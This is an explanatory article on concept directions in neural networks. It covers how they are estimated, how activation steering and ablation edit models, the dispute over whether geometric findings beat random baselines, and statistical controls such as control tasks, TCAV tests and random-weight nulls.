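# Concept directions in neural networks: how separable they are and how selectively they can be edited

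## What is a concept direction, and how is it used to edit a model?

A concept direction is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that researchers take to represent a human concept inside a neural network. The concept may be a language, an emotion, the grammatical number of a noun or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers use these vectors to measure how strongly a concept is present while the network processes an input, and to change what the network produces by adding the vector to its internal state or removing it. The method has roots in work on word meanings and image classifiers, and is now a standard tool for studying and controlling large language models. Much of its appeal is that an edit takes little computation, only a vector addition while the model runs, and doesn't change the trained weights. Establishing whether an edit changes the intended concept and nothing else is much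 harder than making the edit.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes an output from an input through a sequence of arithmetic steps called layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Every layer revises these lists, partly by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

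Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, an activation of 5,120 numbers fixes a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, called the activation space of that layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses models including Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, and Qwen 3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and activations of 5,120.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the activation instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial list of numbers plus everything the layers so far have added, and a contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Adding a vector by hand therefore has the same form as what every layer does. They also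 pointed out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. So no single coordinate of the residual stream has a special meaning, which is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual numbers.

The dot product h·v multiplies the vectors h and v entry by entry and sums the results. If v is a unit vector (length 1), h·v is how far the activation h extends along v. We call this the readout of v. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

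### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase has not become more precise as its use has grown. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies at least three different claims that go by this name.

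The linear representation hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction, so the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" and to the steps between all similar pairs. The second is that the concept can be read linearly, so a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives, say, the log-odds that the output will be in French. The third is that adding a suitable vector switches the output from English to French without changing other concepts. The hypothesis therefore includes selectivity, which is how little an edit changes anything besides its target.

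Park and colleagues proved that the claims fit together under certain conditions. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, as language and gender can ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist). They showed that if a concept has a direction in their sense, it also has a linear readout, and that adding the matching vector raises the concept's probability without changing the probability of any concept causally separable from it. The proof applies only to the last layer, where next-word probabilities are computed directly from dot products, and Lee and colleagues stress that it does not justify conclusions about earlier layers. Experiments most often find the strongest steering effects in those intermediate layers.

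In layers before the last, it may be possible to read a concept but not to change it. *Do vision models know that three is three?*, a 2026 study of number in vision models, points out that a classifier may separate the values of a concept even when there is no consistent direction to move along. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), linear readouts for two behavioural traits accounted for 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in those traits. Adding the direction behind the first readout did not change the model's behaviour, but adding the direction behind the second steered its trait.

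Papers also differ in how general they take the hypothesis to be. The weak form is that some concepts have directions, and the strong form is that all or nearly all do. Lee and colleagues collect known counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is hard to refute, because any concept without a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. In one example from their survey, researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model of the board game Othello. Classifiers for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board information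 was linear, but in terms of player and opponent rather than black and white.

### Three ways to obtain a direction

The most widely used recipe, according to Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, starts from contrasting inputs, some with the concept and some without. One runs the model on both groups, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each group and subtracts:

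v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the mean activation with the concept, μ₀ is the mean without it, and the bars stand for length, so v has length 1. This is the difference of means. The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common and leaves whatever separates them, including unintended differences. Nguyen and Leng give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces these unintended differences only to the extent that they vary from pair to pair.

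In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a version of this recipe on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Even then, features of the text unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readouts. So they found the main axes along which activations varied across emotionally neutral transcripts, and removed these axes from every emotion vector.

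The next recipe trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activation. A logistic probe fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

P(concept present | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction is v = w / ‖w‖, which is perpendicular to the boundary that the probe draws between the two groups. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced such vectors for image classifiers under the name concept activation vectors. They would take photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, train a linear classifier on the activations, and then calculate whether a tiny step along the resulting vector raised the network's score for "zebra".

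A probe and a difference of means can give different directions on the same data, because training adjusts the probe for accuracy alone. If both groups scatter around their means with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which turns the vector away from axes where activations vary a lot for other reasons. Training for accuracy can also lead the probe to use anything that happens to correlate with the label. Park and colleagues note that a probe for French could pick up maleness as well if French text were disproportionately about men. A difference of means could also pick it up.

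High accuracy does not identify a unique direction, either. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares two directions for the same behaviour, a difference of means and a direction from a regularised regression. The two separated unseen examples about equally well. But when the researchers fitted each direction separately on each half of the data, the two differences of means had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and the two regression directions only 0.29.

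A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients z, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Its decoder holds the directions d as the columns of a matrix (the rows, in some papers' notation). A researcher looks at the texts that make one coefficient large, decides what they have in common, and takes the matching column, scaled to length 1, as the direction for that concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) aptly describes a trained SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

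One can also combine columns. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) selects the few whose coefficients rise most on text that shows a behaviour, because their combination should be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a difference of means. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage in comparable settings and uses the difference of means.

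### Three edits

Suppose that v is a unit vector for some concept and a = h·v is its current readout. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, put the common edits into one formula, which, leaving out a constant offset, is

h′ = h + (a′ − a)v

where a′ is the readout that the researcher wants. The edits differ only in the choice of a′.

Steering shifts the readout by a fixed amount α, which gives h′ = h + αv. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates Chinese from English, which reduced Chinese characters from 89% of the output to 0.3%. Steering can also change a model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the measure that ranks chess players by their results. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised its rating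 by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

The strength α has no natural unit. Sofroniew and colleagues give it relative to the average length of an activation at that layer, 0.5 in this experiment. This scaling is useful because the same α turns a short activation further than a long one, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation, but in their tests on seven models, nearly all the concept information was in the angle. Probes did about as well on activations rescaled to a common length as on the originals, and probes that had only the length did little better than guessing. Length still mattered for fluency. Under strong steering, letting it grow a little damaged the text less than holding it fixed.

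Ablation sets the readout to zero by computing h′ = h − (h·v)v. This removes the component of h along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Zero is not always a neutral value, because activations may cluster far from the origin. Srivastav therefore subtracts the mean activation μ first, computing h′ = h − ((h − μ)·v)v, which sets the readout to its average.

A swap replaces an activation's readout with the readout from another input. If s is the activation for that other input, then h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v. For example, if v is a direction for grammatical number, a swap can write the readout from "The boys" into the activation for "The boy". If the direction works as hoped, "are" then becomes a more likely next word than "is".

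### Superposition and a small example

If every concept had a direction perpendicular to all the others, these edits would leave the other readouts unchanged. But a space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a model can exceed this limit, using small artificial networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional ones in directions that were not perpendicular. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition. It causes interference, because an active concept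 also slightly affects the readouts of concepts whose directions overlap with its own. Interference stays low when concepts are rarely active, because two overlapping concepts are then seldom active together. How closely large models follow the toy ones is less certain.

The effect of overlap on an edit is simple arithmetic. Let v be a unit direction for politeness and u a unit direction for formality, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Adding 5 units of v changes the formality readout from h·u to (h + 5v)·u = h·u + 5 × 0.3, a rise of 1.5 that nobody asked for. The other edits leak at the same rate. If politeness starts at 4 and formality at 2, the results are:

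| Edit along the politeness direction | Politeness readout | Formality readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Steering by 5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Swapping in a value of −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

How to interpret the 1.5 depends on three questions that the arithmetic doesn't answer. The first is whether the politeness vector reflects more than chance, since a difference of means will return some vector for almost any two piles of text, including two that differ in nothing of interest. The second is whether the vector is distinct from its neighbours. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 needs an explanation. Politeness and formality may share real content, much as Kim and colleagues found that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Or the polite examples may simply have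 been more formal than the rude ones. The third is whether the edit changes only politeness. A shift in the formality readout affects the output only if later layers use that readout, so we have to check the text the model produces for changes in formality and anything else the edit might have disturbed.

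## Can geometry alone tell a concept direction from a random one?

We can't tell from a list of 4,096 numbers alone whether it came from a careful set of contrasting texts or from a random number generator. To judge a direction by its geometry, we have to compare it with something else, such as another direction, the spread of the activations or the model's weights. Most of these comparisons use a cosine, so we start with the cosine that chance would give.

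### Cosines between random directions

If a unit vector v is equally likely to point in any direction in m dimensions, its cosine with a fixed unit vector u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. Rotating the space doesn't change cosines, so we can assume that u points along the first axis, which makes the cosine v₁, the first entry of v. Its mean is 0 because v and −v are equally likely. The squares of the m entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the variance, which is the average of v₁², is 1/m.

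With m = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016. The distribution is close to normal, so a cosine above 0.1 is more than six standard deviations out, and fewer than one random pair in a billion reaches it. Simulations agree with the formula. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) sampled pairs of vectors in about 8,000 dimensions and found 99.9% of the cosines within ±0.036. Random low-dimensional subspaces are also nearly orthogonal. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used the average angle between such subspaces as its baseline, which was 88.7 degrees in a space with roughly 4,000 dimensions.

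A large cosine is therefore more informative than a small one. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine of 0.3 between politeness and formality in the earlier example would be 21 standard deviations from zero, so we could rule out that two uniformly random vectors produced it. A cosine of 0.01 is what we would expect by chance, and we can't tell from it whether the two vectors represent independent concepts, the same concept badly estimated, or nothing at all. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) also points out that the possible number of near-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension at any fixed tolerance.

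The threshold for a surprising cosine also rises with the number of comparisons. A set of 593 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions contains about 175,000 pairs. The standard deviation of their cosines is only 0.022, but the largest is typically about 0.1.

### The dispute over feature geometry

The best-known argument about what these right angles mean concerns the last step of a language model. The model stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary and scores y as the next token by the dot product of γ(y) with the final activation. Park and colleagues noticed that training constrains only these dot products. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the cosines between unembedding vectors can change. So there is no obvious reason for the ordinary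 cosine between two concepts to mean anything.

Their remedy was to choose a geometry in which causally separable concepts, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, being French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under that assumption the right geometry comes from whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

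where γ̄ is the mean unembedding vector and C is the covariance matrix. Whitening stretches the quiet axes and shrinks the loud ones until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. They called the dot product of whitened vectors the causal inner product.

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) applied this to 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. For each category they estimated a vector ℓ, with a length as well as a direction, that separates the category's words from the rest of the vocabulary. In their theory, the vectors should be selective, so making the output more likely to be an animal shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird. If such vectors exist, ℓ(animal) must be perpendicular to the refinement ℓ(mammal)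 − ℓ(animal), which is added to the animal vector to get the mammal vector. Sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. In the model Gemma-2B, the measured cosines between parents and refinements were close to zero, as predicted.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had run the original code on five nonsense categories, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories gave the same right angles and simplices as the animals. Golechha and colleagues then replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, and the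 patterns appeared again.

#### Why nonsense gives right angles

This result depends on the word list for a child category lying inside the list for its parent. High dimension alone would not produce it. Two unrelated vectors c and p of equal length are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, but the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71, because the difference contains −p.

Suppose that whitening has made all word vectors perpendicular, each with length L. This is exactly achievable if there are no more words than dimensions, and for Gemma's 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions it holds roughly for most pairs. Represent each category by the mean of its words. Take as the parent any n words whatever, and as the child any subset of them. The dot product of the parent with itself is then L²/n. The dot product of the child with the parent is also L²/n, whatever the size of the child. Subtracting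 one from the other gives

(child − parent) · parent = L²/n − L²/n = 0

An appendix of the original paper contains the same derivation, with "dog", "sandwich" and "running" as the child and "France", "scientist" and "diamond" as the parent's other members. Simplices arise just as easily. The means of several separate lists of equal size are perpendicular and equally long, so they are all the same distance from each other and form the corners of a regular simplex.

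Whitening removes the large cosines that might have spoiled the pattern. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) finds that whitening substantially lowers pairwise cosines in all seven embedding models it tests, from word2vec to GPT-2, however uneven the original vectors were. In Gemma, the right angles between parents and refinements disappear without whitening. That fits the objection but doesn't settle the matter, because the theory never predicted right angles under the ordinary dot product. There is also some evidence that whitening brings out real structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that when a dictionary of features was trained on unembedding vectors without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning.

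#### The reply and the better controls

Park, the first author of both original papers, replied in a public comment. He agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines, but disputed one of the plots. It used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and the critics never estimated one for joy. They had nonetheless presented the plot as showing that joy and sadness were perpendicular, which seemed absurd for opposites. When Park estimated vectors for both from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, which is ten standard deviations above the chance average of zero in 2,048 dimensions. It is presumably positive because joy and sadness are both emotions.

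The revised paper adds several controls. In one, replacing the true parent with a randomly chosen category moves the cosine far from zero, as follows from the arithmetic above. This rebuts the claim that everything is perpendicular in high dimensions, but not the argument from nested lists. A stricter control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps the nesting. The right angles remained, so the critics were correct that nesting can produce them without meaning.

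Park and colleagues then removed this nesting by estimating each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosine stayed near zero with the real unembedding vectors but fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. The drop follows from the same arithmetic. Averaging over fewer words raises the parent's dot product with itself to L²/(0.7n), while the average dot product of child and parent stays at L²/n. For a child half the size of its parent, this gives a cosine of −0.24. The cosine stays near zero for real categories because their words have something in common, so the mean of 70% of the animal words is nearly the same vector as the mean of all of them.

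The evidence that a category's words share a common part is stronger than the evidence from right angles. When Park and colleagues fitted a category's vector on 70% of its words, the remaining 30% had readouts near the predicted value, while random words had readouts near zero. After shuffling, the held-out words' readouts also fell to near zero. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had clearly similar vectors, and this similarity also disappeared after shuffling. A reader of the earlier post found that nonsense categories drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary still formed simplices, but smaller ones than the animals did. We would expect this if averaging partly cancels unrelated word vectors but preserves a shared component.

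Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation for this structure. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this association decays roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. They then constructed artificial word vectors from that decay alone, without a language model. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to their parents, as in Gemma, while shuffled parents gave clearly different cosines. The theory also predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish). Gemma's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled labels did, with or without whitening. The hierarchy in the geometry is therefore real, but ordinary word statistics are enough to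 produce it, and it need not reflect a mechanism that the model uses to keep concepts separate.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. Without a comparison to random word contrasts, these values could equally result from whitening.

### Choosing the right random direction

The figure of 1/√m assumes that every direction is equally likely. Directions computed from activations are not like that, because activations vary a lot along some axes and very little along most others. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, and draw two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance Σ. The average of (x·y)² is tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the average squared length of each vector is tr(Σ). A typical cosine is therefore about √tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ), which equals 1/√D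 if we define the effective dimension as

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

If all m axes have equal variance, D = m, and if only k of them share all the variance equally, D = k. With D = 50, chance cosines are about 0.14, so the cosine of 0.1 that looked like a one-in-a-billion event is unremarkable.

Even without extreme concentration of variance, the effective dimension can be small. If ten of 4,096 axes hold half the variance and the others share the rest evenly, it is only 40. The chance level also depends on where the concept direction points. For a fixed unit vector u, the typical cosine with a random vector drawn with covariance Σ is √(uᵀΣu / tr Σ), which is 0.22 if u lies along one of the ten high-variance axes and 0.011 if it lies along one of the others.

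Measurements on real models show similar unevenness. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) gives an effective rank of 95 for the 768-dimensional embeddings of the image model CLIP, and 205 for another image model, DINOv2. In each model, that number of leading directions carries about two thirds of the squared length. After whitening, CLIP's leading 95 carry only 95/768, or 12%, and the other 673 low-variance directions dominate every cosine. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that directions from sparse autoencoders are also uneven. The variances of the cloud they form follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers.

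Researchers can choose among several random controls, each of which keeps more of the real situation than the one before:

| Control | How to draw it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draw every entry from a normal distribution and scale to length 1 | The number of dimensions |
| Covariance-matched | Multiply such a draw by Σ^(1/2) before scaling | Also the uneven spread of activations |
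| Shuffled-label | Reassign the labels at random and repeat the whole recipe | Also the inputs, the group sizes and the method of estimation |

For a difference of means between two large groups, the last two controls are nearly the same, because shuffling the labels gives a difference whose covariance is proportional to Σ. The controls differ for other ways of computing a direction. An ideal probe, for instance, includes the factor Σ⁻¹, which turns even a meaningless direction towards the axes with low variance.

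Shared data can have a larger effect. Suppose someone computes two concept directions by subtracting the same neutral group from two other groups, and all three groups are the same size and differ only by chance. Both directions contain the same error from the neutral group, so their expected cosine is about 0.5. A uniform or covariance-matched control would not reveal this, but shuffling the labels across all three groups would. Shuffling also needs care, because with the nested word lists the shuffled control reproduced the effect being tested, and only a change in the sampling separated the two explanations.

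### A matched-spectrum test on 17 models

Another control keeps the variances of a covariance matrix but randomises its axes. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used it in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* to test whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another. Their method whitens the source-language direction, rotates it to match the target language, and undoes the whitening there. They scored the result by its cosine similarity to the direction computed in the target language.

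Across 17 models and four language pairs, the whitened method beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, with an average cosine gain of 0.0009. A version with the real variances on random axes beat it in 51.0%, with an average gain of 0.0010. A paired test found no significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.95). The particular axes of the causal inner product therefore contributed nothing measurable to this task, though they could still be useful for other tasks. The real method also barely beat plain rotation, so there was little benefit for the axes to explain.

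The same study did find a difference between concept directions and random ones. Acharya and colleagues took 27 concepts, such as verb tense, gender and the relation of a country to its capital, and computed a difference of means for each from final-layer activations. They then ordered the axes of the unembedding covariance from highest to lowest variance and measured how much of each direction's squared length lay along each axis. The axes holding the first 75.8% of the variance accounted for half the squared length of random directions, on average, compared with the first 92.6% for concept directions. Concept directions therefore lie more along the low-variance axes than random ones do, which the study calls spectral anti-concentration.

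The gap was clear in 14 of the 17 models. It was almost absent in two Llama models, and in OLMoE the concept directions lay more in the loud (high-variance) axes than random ones did. A second measure, the signed area between the concept curve and an even spread, was negative in all 17 models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random directions also score below zero (between −0.16 and −0.21 in the Qwen models). They do so because they spread evenly over axes whose variances are very uneven.

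Subtracting word pairs could have produced the effect, because two related words share much of their loud component, which cancels in the difference. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with SAE directions and with probes, which don't require subtracting pairs. The scores were again negative, ranging from −0.19 to −0.28 for the SAE directions. The probe result for Qwen2.5-3B adds little evidence, because its score of −0.185 is barely below the −0.175 of random directions in the same model.

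Directions built from the unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. Differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" leaned towards the loud axes, with scores of 0.05 to 0.10, while differences between randomly paired words scored about −0.10. This comparison held in all four models tested. Its control is a good one because the random pairs use the same vocabulary and the same subtraction. The activation results would be more convincing with a similar control, because differences between the activations of any two words may avoid the loud axes, whether or not the words differ in a concept.

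The loud axes may partly encode grammar. In six of eight models, classifiers identified parts of speech better from the loudest tenth of the axes than from the quietest tenth, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, showed the reverse. All of these differences are averages over many concepts or words, and the distributions overlap. A vector drawn at random within the quiet axes would pass the same spectral test as a concept direction without representing anything.

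## Could the same methods find a direction where there is no concept?

A difference of means and a probe both return a direction even if the network has never represented the concept. To find out how good the results can look in that case, researchers run the whole method with the concept removed and compare the outcome with the real one. They can remove the concept from the labels, the example images, the network's weights, or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

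### Probes and random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, removed it from the labels. They wanted to know whether a probe for parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns them from its own training examples, since a flexible probe could simply memorise that "dog" is a noun. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags in similar proportions, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help with these labels. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. The control-task gap is then

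gap = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang called this difference selectivity, a word that we reserve for edits.

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random labels, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the gap to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points. Ranking layers by this gap instead of by accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher than its second on real labels, but its gap was 5.4 points smaller.

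A small gap can reflect what the layer stores rather than a probe that memorises too much. The random tag depends only on which word it is, so a layer that stores word identity clearly makes the control task easy for any probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this made one probe look like the worst in the comparison, because it reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one control tag, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation.

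Random labels are a better control when they preserve the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from the model's written-out reasoning rescues the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they must be using something besides position. The average gap was 0.263 in the Qwen model and 0.284 in the Llama model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

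### The TCAV significance test

Kim and colleagues faced the same problem with images, because even a random set of photographs yields a concept vector. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), therefore ends in a significance test. For stripes and zebras, the steps are:

1. Compute a concept vector v at one layer from images of striped things and a batch of random images.
2. For each zebra image x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(x)·v, where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the activation. S(x) is positive if a tiny step along v raises the score.
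3. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity.
4. Repeat these steps with the same striped images and fresh random batches, typically 500 times.
5. Use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from the neutral value of 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple hypotheses.

This test shows whether the result depends on which random images were in the batch. It is worse at rejecting a meaningless concept, because the concept images stay the same in all 500 runs. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photographs, each batch also contains 50, v is a difference of means, and all zebra images have the same gradient. The mean of the 50 concept photographs will by chance lie slightly to one side of the overall average along that gradient, and this offset is the same in every run. In this simple model the expected TCAV score is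 equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and 500 runs are enough to distinguish it from 0.5 unless it lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. A meaningless concept would therefore pass about nine times in ten. Real gradients vary from image to image, which changes that figure, but the remedy is still to run the test with many random sets in place of the concept images as well, and compare the real score with theirs.

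### Why the score can stay noisy

Even for a real concept, the TCAV score can vary from run to run. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) kept the concept images fixed and varied the number N of random images. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, and confirms this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off.

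It levels off because the score counts only signs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the sensitivity of one image as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. It is then positive with probability

p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The image contributes a vote of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and this vote has variance p(1 − p). If the concept has no effect on the image, μ is 0, p stays at 1/2, and the variance stays at its maximum of 1/4 however large N becomes. The sensitivity itself shrinks towards zero, but its sign remains a coin toss. Weak effects need a very large N. With μ/σ = 0.02, the variance is 0.24 at N = 100, 0.13 at N = 2,500 and 0.02 at N = 10,000. Averaging over many zebra images doesn't solve this, because all their votes depend on the same vector and borderline ones can flip together.

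Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into s batches and averaging the s scores, as Kim and colleagues did, because the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Schnoor and colleagues object that each batch's vector is noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. If the full set of images gives p = 0.98, five batches give an expected score of only 0.82.

Their alternative, α-TCAV, computes one vector from all the images and replaces the vote with Φ(αS), which is close to 0 or 1 for strong sensitivities and close to 1/2 for weak ones. Setting α = √N/σ makes this value equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand. Setting α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ gives the same expected score as averaging over s batches, with roughly a third less variance. Because σ varies, they estimate it for each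 image.

Smoothing reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. With α = √N/σ, the vote of an exactly neutral image is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4, again whatever the value of N. In tests on photographs of birds, standard TCAV had the most variable scores, though smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. Smoothing also can't correct for some attributes being more common in some species than in others, which makes a vector computed from the pooled photographs partly represent species. When Schnoor and colleagues averaged contrasts within each species instead, the share of images with positive sensitivity could change considerably.

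### Random weights as the null hypothesis

A network's input already contains a lot of information, and a probe may find that information in the activations even if training contributed nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes randomising the network itself. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

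To apply the idea to a neural network, one takes B copies of the same architecture with random weights, runs the same method on each, and records the same measure of success T, such as probe accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

Some ordinary probe results look much less impressive against this null. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance at every layer of the language model BERT. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. A random network can do this well because it still gives each word its own fixed vector. The average over a review therefore preserves information about which words occurred, and the probe itself can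 learn that "awful" predicts a negative review. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks.

Randomising only some of the weights gives a more specific test. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, researchers kept the trained embeddings (the initial vectors for each token) and randomised the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places, and probes after the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers. Much of the geography that a probe finds in this model is therefore already in the embeddings. Golechha and colleagues used this kind of null in the dispute over right angles, when they replaced trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

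| Null model | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on that block? |
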